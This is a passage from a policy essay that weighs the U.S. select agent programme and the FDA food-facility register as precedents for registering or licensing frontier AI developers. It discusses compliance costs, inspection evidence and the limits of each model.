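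Nearly all these costs come from security, background checks, inventories and permission to transfer agents. Food businesses register for free. The evidence is therefore a good reason not to impose Title II on thousands of low-risk laboratories, but a weak reason to oppose a register without those requirements. A frontier developer could also afford more than a university department. Even the highest estimate, $730,400, is about 0.15 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which New York requires a developer to register. A delay of several months might cost such a developer far more.

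### Which precedents people have used for AI

Writers on AI who borrow from the FDA often have its approval of new products in mind. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) responded to calls for scrutiny before AI systems reach the market. Carpenter (2024) warns in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a simple version of the approval model, in which a company must carry out experiments to earn a licence, would suit frontier AI badly.

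McKernon and colleagues seem to be alone in citing the food-facility register. They include it in a list of FDA registers and describe what a food business must report, but do not examine how accurate the register is or whether it has prevented any harm. The example supports their point that registers are common, but it does not show that an AI register would work.

The laboratory rules have received more attention. Anderljung and colleagues, like *Certified Safe*, say that oversight may have to begin before a model's release. They note that flying experimental aircraft and working with select agents already require approval at the research stage in the United States. They describe the select agent rules only briefly, as evidence that such licences exist. They would license AI only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods seemed inadequate, and they thought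 licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya examined the Federal Select Agent Program in much more detail. They reviewed published evidence and interviewed three former CDC officials who had worked with the programme as inspectors, all of whom considered its licensing effective. The programme suspended or revoked ten institutions' registrations between 2003 and 2016, and about 300 institutions were registered in 2016. From 2014 to 2021 it received 113 requests concerning experiments that might need special approval. Only 20 needed it, and officials refused eight because the work could have made a disease harder to control.

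Those eight refusals are better evidence than anything the food register offers, because officials stopped particular experiments before they began, though nobody can know how many of those experiments would have caused harm. The interviews deserve less weight, since three people were judging a system they had helped to run. One of them, by then a senior official at a laboratory, said a colleague faced a year's wait for registration. The programme has been less severe recently, with no suspensions or refused experiments in 2024.

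Anderson-Samways and Acharya also cite an analysis of about 2,250 violations, in which unannounced inspections found more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. Two of their interviewees said that laboratories tidy up when they know an inspector is coming. Inspectors may choose to surprise laboratories they already distrust, which would exaggerate the difference, but this evidence still supports surprise visits more directly than the FDA's food figures do.

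For AI, they suggest licensing only high-risk research, with trained government inspectors who can call on outside experts. The inspectors would use checklists for known dangers and assess other risks case by case. If nobody could assess a risk reliably, they think it might be necessary to slow or pause development. They criticise the select agent rules for missing engineered pathogens that are not on the list, and for responding to past attacks instead of anticipating new dangers. They acknowledge that some of their lessons rest on general arguments about regulation, not on the programme's record.

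### Is Title II the better precedent?

For a laboratory known to hold something dangerous, Title II is a closer precedent than the food rules. It applies to the same kind of place, covers few enough sites for frequent inspections and lets officials act before anyone falls ill. Neither Title II nor the food rules have been shown to have prevented an attack. Morse reports that laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and none of theft. The only confirmed loss occurred during one of 3,412 transfers, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the sample. These figures are reassuring, but there are no comparable ones from before the rules.

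Title II suits biology better than AI in one important way. A university that wants to study plague can follow a biosafety manual based on decades of experience, and an inspector can check the rooms against it. AI developers have no equally well-tested manual, so officials would have much less guidance when judging a training run.

AI may also be easier to control because frontier models do not occur in nature. Someone with microbiological training can isolate many select agents from nature, as Morse notes, so locking every laboratory freezer would not keep them out of reach. A developer has to train a frontier model on a great many computers, which gives officials a chance to intervene, at least until someone copies the weights or learns to train an equally capable model cheaply.

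Title III is the better model for reaching laboratories that hold nothing on the select agent list. With a register like the FDA's, the government could ask every laboratory that grows human pathogens for its address, without first deciding which are dangerous. The register would miss people who lie, but it would be a small burden on the others.
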